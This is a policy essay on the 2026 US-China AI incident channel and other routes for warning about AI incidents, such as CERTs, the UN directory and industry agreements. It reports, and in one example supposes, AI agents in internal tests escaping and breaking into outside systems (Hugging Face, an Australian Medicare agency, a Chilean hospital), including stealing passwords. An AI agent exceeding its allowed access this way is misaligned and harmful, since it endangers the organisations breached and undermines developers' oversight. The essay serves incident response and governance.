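The notice should also state that it is not an admission of legal fault. Similarly, under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Gomez and colleagues credit this principle with making people willing to report near misses.

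Chile could check the times and addresses against its own records within minutes, and could ask for the preserved logs later.

Even a short notice could help an attacker. Anyone who read this one before the hospital group disabled the account would know that a working password was available online. The developer should therefore phone the hospital group first, and the government notice should follow as soon as the account is disabled.

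A flaw in software that thousands of organisations use is harder to handle, because they can't all fix it in an hour. The notice could name the product and a temporary precaution, such as switching off remote access, and leave out the method of attack until the maker has a repair ready. But a skilled hacker needs only the product's name to know where to look. Waiting a few days for the repair may be safer if the agent has stopped and no one else seems to be using the flaw, but if the attack is still spreading, the other country needs the warning at once.

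Competitors would learn much less, because times, addresses and account names don't explain how to build a model. Naming an unreleased model could reveal that it exists and what it can do, so the notice should say only "an unreleased model". The nuclear convention lets a government supply information in confidence, but neither the United States nor China could force the other to keep it confidential. Whoever writes the notice should assume that the other side's intelligence agencies will read and keep all of it. The notice can still include useful facts, such as the server address and stolen credentials that linked the two companies' investigations of the Hugging Face break-in.

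## The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have said that the channel was working, who would answer it or which incidents they would report.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on selling them AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America, supported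 by technical agencies. The Americans treated AI as a security problem, while the Chinese seemed more interested in steadying the relationship.

A planned second round of talks never took place under Biden, but in November 2024 he and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump showed little interest in reviving the talks until he visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned an incident channel in those remarks.

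That idea became public on 20 September, after Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for several hours in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the meeting also covered tariffs and investment. China's Commerce Ministry later called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

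Economic negotiators had replaced the diplomats and security officials of 2024. This probably helped, since Bessent and He already met regularly and had their presidents' attention. But neither man's office is the obvious place to investigate a computer break-in. The arrangement also means that a collapse in the trade talks could disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

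### What the two governments announced

Xi's visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. Shortly before midnight, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with two short items on AI. The leaders had set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. A few hours before the fact sheet appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement.

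China's version appeared on Saturday as part of an eight-point list. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes from the Chinese version, which closely matches the American one apart from the name of the technology. China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American term "super intelligence" but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both sides promised another exchange, the United States by November and China in November.

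The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government has explained how the military channel would relate to the AI channel. If an AI system caused an accident involving a warship, officials would have to decide which one to use.

Trump was careful to limit what he had agreed to. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote before the summit that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". On the Saturday he told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he did not want to open up its technology to China.

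### What happened in November

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November, saying that the two countries were still establishing a direct channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, which China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned. The United States hoped to discuss both matters with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) from 凤凰网, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix TV.

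Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government's summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

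Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Reuters' report of the interview, as carried by AsiaOne, does not mention the incident channel. Trump told a press conference the same day that the two countries could work on safeguards together and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

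It is unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government seems to have announced that date. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that officials met on the 27th or published a result. They may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. They may also have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round, since VOA had reported that it would probably take place around or during the summit.

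A missed or silent round would matter because the September talks left the practical questions for November. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a Chinese official involved in the negotiations said time had been very short. The questions it lists as unresolved include which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The account also wants consequences for a side that fails to report, which would be a firmer commitment than Bessent has described in public.

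EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found most of these questions unanswered on 17 November, and nothing published since appears to answer them.

| Question | What the governments had published by early December |
|---|---|
| Have both agreed to a channel? | Yes, in separate statements, but no signed text |
| Is it working? | No start date; on 10 November Bessent described it as still being set up |
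| Who answers at each end? | Nothing, although Bessent and He lead the wider dialogue |
| Which incidents count? | No definition; Bessent has spoken of "national security" and serious incidents |
| How fast must a warning go? | Promptly, according to Bessent, but no deadline |
| What must it contain? | Nothing |
| What must companies do? | Nothing |
| What should the recipient do next? | Nothing |

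Parts of this channel may exist in private, since there are good reasons not to publish the number of an emergency line. But AI companies, at least, would need to know whom to notify, and neither government has given them public instructions.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday in December that a test agent has taken passwords from a parcel company in Hangzhou. The engineer stops the agent, but somebody still has to tell the company to change its passwords. It is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in China.

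The laboratory's managers and lawyers would first decide whether to tell the US government. They would probably have no legal duty to report, and might spend the weekend finding out more before they did. If they did report at once, they would probably call the agency they knew best, such as the FBI. Whoever answered would have to know that a channel to China existed and which office ran it.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in each country's existing AI safety institution. That would give companies one place to call. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that his state could start cooperating with China before the federal government was ready. California receives incident reports, but a state official could hardly reassure Beijing that the US government had not ordered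 an intrusion.

Once the report reached the right office, federal officials would have to agree to send it. The Treasury might want to warn China at once, while an intelligence agency might see working passwords for a large Chinese company as an opportunity. Lawyers would want to remove trade secrets. If every warning needed a meeting between departments, approval could easily become the slowest step. Officials could avoid this delay by agreeing on a standard form in advance and letting a duty officer send it without further permission.

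The message would then reach somebody in Beijing on a Saturday, who would need to be awake, able to read it and authorised to accept it. A junior official who received an unexpected admission from the Americans might wait for a superior's approval before acknowledging it. Until then, the American sender could not tell whether the warning had arrived.

The warning would then have to pass from the office that handles relations with the United States to people who handle computer security. Several Chinese agencies could receive it, including the internet regulator, the police and the Ministry of State Security. The agency would probably check whether the Americans were trying to trick a Chinese company into revealing something. The easiest way would be to ask the parcel company to search its records for the listed addresses.

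The agency's call could still go wrong at the parcel company, where an official might reach the public relations office or a manager afraid of being blamed for the break-in. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread in a public mailbox, even though there was no language barrier and no foreign government in between.

The parcel company might also find something the laboratory needed to know, such as a login after the engineer had stopped the agent, which would mean somebody else had the passwords. The news would have to go back through the same offices, and Chinese officials might hesitate to let a company's security records leave the country.

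The warning's outward journey has six handovers: from the engineer to the managers, to a federal agency, to the office running the channel, to its counterpart in Beijing, to a Chinese security agency and finally to the parcel company. The warning would arrive in a day if each handover took four hours, but ten days later, on the second Monday, if each waited for the next working morning.

A warning that took even a day would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, so the channel would be more useful for cleaning up afterwards.

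A warning from China to the United States would have different weak points. Chinese companies are used to reporting to their regulators within hours, though the binding rules mainly cover incidents on the companies' own networks. American agencies regularly warn companies about intrusions, so passing the warning on to American companies should be easier. The hardest step might be for the Chinese government to admit to the United States that a Chinese model had failed.

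### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original line between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones, so that each side had a written text and its translators had time to work.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slow their messages were. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had depended on a telegraph company's messenger, and he later recalled hoping the young man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to Lawfare. Operators at both ends tested the new line every hour, even when there was no crisis.

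The best precedent for an AI warning came four years later. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Israel called the attack a mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have thought it was intervening in the war. President Johnson therefore used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

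Johnson's message worked under favourable conditions. The Soviets could watch the aircraft to see whether they attacked anyone, and Kosygin knew who else to tell. A Chinese official reading a warning about a runaway AI agent would have much less evidence to check it against.

The US-Soviet hotline could not ensure that either side told the truth. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

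The line between the United States and the Soviet Union became more useful as the two governments added to it. In 1971, eight years after setting it up, they first agreed on what sort of accident required a message. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres, which exchanged routine notices about missile tests and inspections. The United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2016 President Obama used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

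The hotline's history suggests that the US-China channel can be useful before both governments have defined an incident, because the hotline was also set up before its definitions were agreed. But from the start, the hotline had equipment, hourly tests and operators to answer messages.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but these hotlines have worked poorly in crises.

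On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats and officers called their Chinese contacts for hours without an answer. China held the crew for 11 days.

In February 2023 a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course, and the American government called it a spying device. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

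The hotline equipment worked in 2023, but Chinese leaders chose not to use it, partly because refusing a call is a way of protesting. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines in general, arguing that a reliable way to calm things down encourages the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China's coast.

That objection is weaker for AI accidents. OpenAI was not trying to find out what China would tolerate when its agents broke into other people's computers, and a warning line would not have encouraged them. China would also have more to gain from answering than it did in 2001, when it already knew whose aircraft had collided with its fighter and the Americans could tell it little that it urgently needed. After an unexplained intrusion into a Chinese bank, the caller might be the only person who knew what had happened.

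The balloon is a more worrying comparison. China offered an innocent explanation within a day of the balloon becoming public, but it did not persuade the Americans. If a Chinese AI agent were found inside an American power company, Beijing's notice would give a similar explanation, and American officials would judge it with the balloon in mind.

China has also suspended military talks to punish the United States, most notably in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. One of the suspended forums was a regular meeting on safety at sea, which resumed in 2024. Officers from both countries held its latest annual session in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), while their presidents were meeting in Shenzhen. Routine contact between specialists can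 evidently resume after a break of nearly two years, although it would have been no help in an incident during the break.

### The cyber arrangement of 2015

The closest predecessor of the AI channel is an agreement that Xi and Obama announced on 25 September 2015, during Xi's previous state visit. Each government promised timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious computer activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and a hotline would handle stalled requests. The two governments also promised not to steal trade secrets to benefit their companies.

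The 2015 announcement was much more detailed than anything published about the AI channel. It named the departments that would take part and set a deadline for the first meeting, which took place that December. The hotline was operating by the following year.

In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the ministers' meetings with a new dialogue, which met on cyber matters once and then lapsed. By the end of 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise on trade secrets. The requests for help had depended on each side trusting the other to investigate honestly, and the accusations left little reason for that trust.

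The cyber hotline mostly carried requests from the victim's government for the other government to investigate people on its own territory. An AI channel would start with an advantage, because a warning about a rogue agent gives the recipient information it can use even if it trusts the sender very little. The parcel company in Hangzhou, for example, could change its passwords whatever Beijing thought of Washington's motives.

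### Whether a thin channel is worth having

Most specialists who have commented on the plan support it but expect little from it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times. He worries that if an agent got into sensitive infrastructure today, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Kelly and her colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology in California emphasize getting into the habit of talking before a crisis.

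Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would accept less than a working channel in the short term. He told VOA that the easiest thing to achieve is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation might be valuable, but it wouldn't give the United States a way to warn China about an incident.

Skeptics mostly question whether the announcement has any substance. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that what matters is whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information but that distrust could hold it back. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, suggested that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. On that view, the channel could remain only an item in a fact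 sheet, useful to two presidents who wanted a result from their summit.

Writing for the Chinese news organisation Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Preventing incidents would certainly be better than apologising promptly for them. But rules about release would affect how each country's companies compete, so they would be much harder to agree on than a telephone number. They also would not have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, which happened during internal tests.

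The supporters have the better argument that a channel is worth having. A voluntary line with a competent person at each end would cost almost nothing, and it would be useful even if the governments never agreed on a definition. The *Liberty* message needed only a working line and somebody willing to answer. But the doubters have the better argument about the channel's present state, because so far neither government has shown publicly that it has a working line for AI or somebody willing to answer it.

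A channel that was agreed on but never staffed could also do some harm if officials came to rely on it, because they might mistake an unanswered message for a sign of attack. Regular test messages would reduce this danger. A few notices about minor incidents would also help, because both governments could discover that a message had gone to the wrong office while little was at stake. Triolo added that the channel would last only if each side protected the sensitive information it received. The governments could use the same notices to test this with little at risk.

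Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year and an obvious occasion to announce that the channel is open. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and the United States has tightened restrictions on AI chips since September. They could leave the channel's technical details to their officials, but they would have to tell those officials to respond to messages on it even when relations are bad.

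## Channels for other governments, security teams and companies

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September includes only those two countries, so Australia could not have received a warning about the Medicare intrusion through it. Australia and the 190 or so other countries whose people use American and Chinese models depend on channels that governments and companies built for other purposes, mainly computer security, and on a few recent promises about AI.

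| Channel | Who is in it | What it carries | How fast | Does it bind anyone? | Any public case of an AI incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National computer emergency teams | More than 100 countries, including the United States and China | Signs of a break-in; flaws in software | Minutes to days, with no common deadline | Mostly not, though EU law binds its members | None across a border |
| UN contact directory | More than 120 governments | Messages about computer incidents | Test messages ask for a reply within 24 hours | No | No |
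| EU AI Office | EU countries and providers of the most capable models | Reports of serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, providers must report | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing models | Occasional meetings | No | No |
| OECD incident monitor | Anyone can read it | Summaries of news articles | After the press has the story | No | Yes, but second-hand |
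| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous abilities | Continuous, with no deadline | No, it is voluntary | No specific incident |
| Direct notice | A developer and its victim | Whatever the developer chooses to tell | From the same day to 30 days after discovery in the two main cases | Usually not | Yes, to more than 100 organisations |
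| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Alerts about serious incidents, once the signers arrange them | No deadline | No | No |
| US-China expert dialogues | Scholars and former officials, sometimes with serving ones | Ideas for rules and procedures | Months between meetings | No | No |

### Computer emergency teams

A computer emergency response team, often called a CERT, helps organisations in its country deal with break-ins and warns them about new threats. The first opened in Pittsburgh in 1988, weeks after Robert Morris's self-copying program spread.

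In the earlier example, a Californian company's agent, running on Finnish servers, overloaded a Chilean hospital group's booking system. Chile's team could send its Finnish counterpart the address of the machine responsible, the times of the logins and a description of the traffic. The Finnish team would find out which data centre owned the address and phone the centre. Two specialists could do this within an hour without asking a minister for permission, and neither would need to know that the intruder was an AI agent.

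Teams often mark their messages with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely they may be shared. Red means only the recipients may see the message. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them share it with other security specialists, and clear lets them publish it. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignored them would soon stop receiving messages.

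Even a very small country can benefit. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, set up its team in 2016 and belongs to a network of Pacific teams. Its delegate said in July 2026 that these relationships had brought help quickly when attackers hit the country's health system the year before, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later jointly said who was responsible. But Tonga was asking friends for help with a deliberate attack, and a country on bad terms with the developer's government could expect a less frank answer.

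These teams are better at stopping an intrusion than at explaining it. The Finnish team could identify the American customer but couldn't make that customer reveal what it had told the agent to do. An emergency team could also do little if a foreign chatbot gave patients bad medical advice, because there would be no break-in to trace.

EU law makes part of this system compulsory. Under a 2022 directive called NIS2, important companies and public bodies must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and the authorities must, where appropriate, tell other affected EU countries. The duty begins only when the victim learns of the incident, so it wouldn't have helped an agency that, like Services Australia, hadn't noticed the intrusion.

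### The UN contact directory

The UN keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact about computer incidents. UN experts first mentioned national contacts in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, but governments did not agree to set one up until 2022, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 countries, and had more than 120 by October 2025, according to *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (Digital Watch, 2025).

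UN staff test the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. They sent the first test in June 2024 and helped run the first simulated incident in March 2025. Dominioni writes that governments have not yet agreed on a standard message template, although the UN has circulated an example. Some governments objected to using the directory to pass judgment on other countries' conduct. A factual notice about a runaway agent should avoid that objection, since the sender would be reporting a failure on its own side.

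A break-in by an AI agent is a computer incident, so governments could start using the directory for such cases without negotiating anything new, though it is less certain that they would. Argentina's delegate told the July meeting that regular tests were not enough and governments also needed the confidence to use the directory in a real incident.

Vanuatu's delegate was worried about having too many channels. Besides the directory, there are the emergency teams' own contacts, regional arrangements and a round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention. In a small administration, these often depend on "the same handful of officials", according to the United Nations transcript. A separate channel for AI incidents would give those officials one more to monitor. Vanuatu asked instead for clear guidance on when to use each channel.

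### Government bodies for AI

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of ten AI institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

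The new name accurately describes the network's work. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members compared ways of testing agents and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has no announced role in incidents, and China is not a member, but it could still help after a first warning. An emergency team can block an agent's address but may not know whether other companies' models are likely to behave the same way, and the institutes are well placed to test that.

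Canada's institute also argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods, but should hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. That would be a sensible rule for incident notices too.

The OECD's incident monitor collects news articles, which an AI system summarises and labels, sometimes with odd results. One entry, *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*, combines reports of escaped agents with American officials' warnings of possible military action to stop China's progress in AI. The summary mentions software that had already infiltrated computer systems, yet the system labelled the event a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The OECD cautions that such entries are not its official view. The monitor and the common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025 can help researchers count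 and compare incidents later, but victims need to be warned before an incident reaches the news.

The EU AI Office is more useful for urgent warnings, because it receives developers' reports of serious incidents. It could use one company's report to warn all 27 EU countries. The AI Act also lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Countries without one, which might include Chile, could receive only non-confidential information.

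### Company routes

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds:

- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
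- threats, meaning attempts to get at models or manipulate them without permission;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security. They have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

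An agent that breaks into a government website does not fit this list well. The agreement's "threats" are attacks on AI models, but in the Medicare intrusion an AI agent was the attacker. OpenAI could have reported it under the third heading, as evidence of what its agents might do, and the other five companies could then have searched their own records for similar cases. But only members receive the information, so neither Services Australia nor Hugging Face would have received it.

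The Forum plans to bring in more companies and is exploring how to share information with governments. Chinese developers seem unlikely to join soon. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' answers.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants to keep this sharing separate from legal reporting, because companies would say less if taking part could trigger a duty to report. That concern is reasonable for jailbreaks and near misses, but it is a poor reason to keep an incident from a victim whose passwords are exposed. The Forum's preferred reporting deadlines, which would allow "thorough analysis", could also delay telling victims unless companies send a short warning first.

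So far, developers have mostly warned victims directly. This can be the fastest route, since no official has to approve the message, but it fails if the developer contacts the wrong person, as OpenAI did when it emailed a public mailbox in Australia. A developer could guard against this by also calling the victim's national emergency team. The Australian Signals Directorate runs a 24-hour cyber security hotline, but it heard about the Medicare intrusion from Services Australia, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had called the hotline on 10 September, the directorate could have found the right people at the agency that day.

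Organisations can make themselves easier to reach too. Many websites already publish a file called security.txt, which tells outsiders where to report a flaw. An organisation could add a separate contact for reporting that somebody has already broken in. With such a contact, Services Australia's staff might have treated OpenAI's message as an emergency.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and others, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share warnings. Its first signers were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's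 *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which takes the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, adds four civil society groups. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months before the two companies signed.

The signers agreed to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to have ways to shut down their systems. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

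The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

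Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed for themselves, so they can send warnings even if the American government does not take part. The absence of other companies matters more. Google and Meta, which have both disclosed intrusions by their agents, were not among the first signers, and neither was any Chinese developer.

The French government's statement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He suggested that anyone judging the industry's voluntary standards talk to families in Tumbler Ridge, where a user whom OpenAI had not reported to the police carried out a school shooting.

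He is right that nobody can enforce the Call. But even a company that wants to keep its promise would struggle to, because the signers have not published a list of people to warn. The six governments could solve this quickly if each gave the ten companies a duty officer's phone number.

### Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Scholars and former officials from the United States and China also meet in "Track 2" dialogues, which have no official standing. Serving officials join them in "Track 1.5" dialogues. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI on its agenda. Chinese government agencies and think tanks took part, along with Americans from organisations such as the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua University centre where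 Xiao Qian works have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, and have published a glossary of AI terms.

The participants can't see an AI company's logs and usually can't speak for their governments, so they are poorly suited to delivering warnings. But they can help prepare before an incident, for example by drafting a notice form or rehearsing a response, without committing either government to anything. They could also find out before an emergency whether Americans and Chinese understand "loss of control" differently.

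### A line for two countries or for every country

Supporters of a small line can argue that two governments can agree faster than 120, since the UN directory took 11 years from first mention to opening. But the directory now has named contacts, regular tests and at least one completed exercise. By early December, none of these had been made public for the US-China channel.

Secrecy is another argument for keeping a line small, but even on a large line, a government can reduce the risk of leaks by warning only the countries affected. Suppose each government that receives a warning has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the victims can protect themselves. If 120 governments receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. If an agent has stolen passwords in five countries and the government warns only those five, the chance is about 5%. A government needs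 to warn everyone only about a problem that could affect almost anyone, such as a flaw in widely used software, and that warning can leave out how the attack works.

Separate lines would also be hard to run in large numbers. Connecting every pair among 120 countries would take 7,140 of them. Even if only the United States and China sent warnings, they would need 237 lines, including the one between them. Most would rarely carry a message, but somebody would still have to staff and test them.

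Regional groups are a possible compromise. According to interface's *cyber confidence building measures*, they can design measures for countries that face similar threats, and they often include neighbours that don't get on. In AI incidents, however, the developer is usually outside the region. Australia would first have to hear about a rogue agent from an American company or the US government, and the Pacific network could then pass the news to Tonga within hours.

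The best reason for a separate US-China line is that the two governments have more to tell each other. If an American AI agent stole passwords in Tonga, officials there would mainly need to know which ones to change. If it stole passwords in China, officials there would also want convincing evidence that the US government hadn't ordered the theft, and neither government would want to discuss that in front of a hundred other governments.

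That is a good reason to have the line, but not to leave everyone else without one, because the United States and China might find a fault in a model used worldwide and tell only each other. The nuclear accident convention is open to all countries and also lets governments make their own arrangements with each other. The two countries could do something similar for AI by promising to warn any third country that an incident is harming, through the UN directory or its emergency team.

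António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went much further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). An independent body could question a government that kept quiet about an incident, as the World Health Organization can with an outbreak. But the deadline looks optimistic, because neither the United States nor China has signed even the non-binding Paris Call. Libnanews reports that Britain hopes to make progress on international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members.

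Governments can share warnings before a global framework exists. UN working groups were due to take up the contact directory in December, and the next practice incident they run could involve an AI agent that has broken into a foreign government's website.
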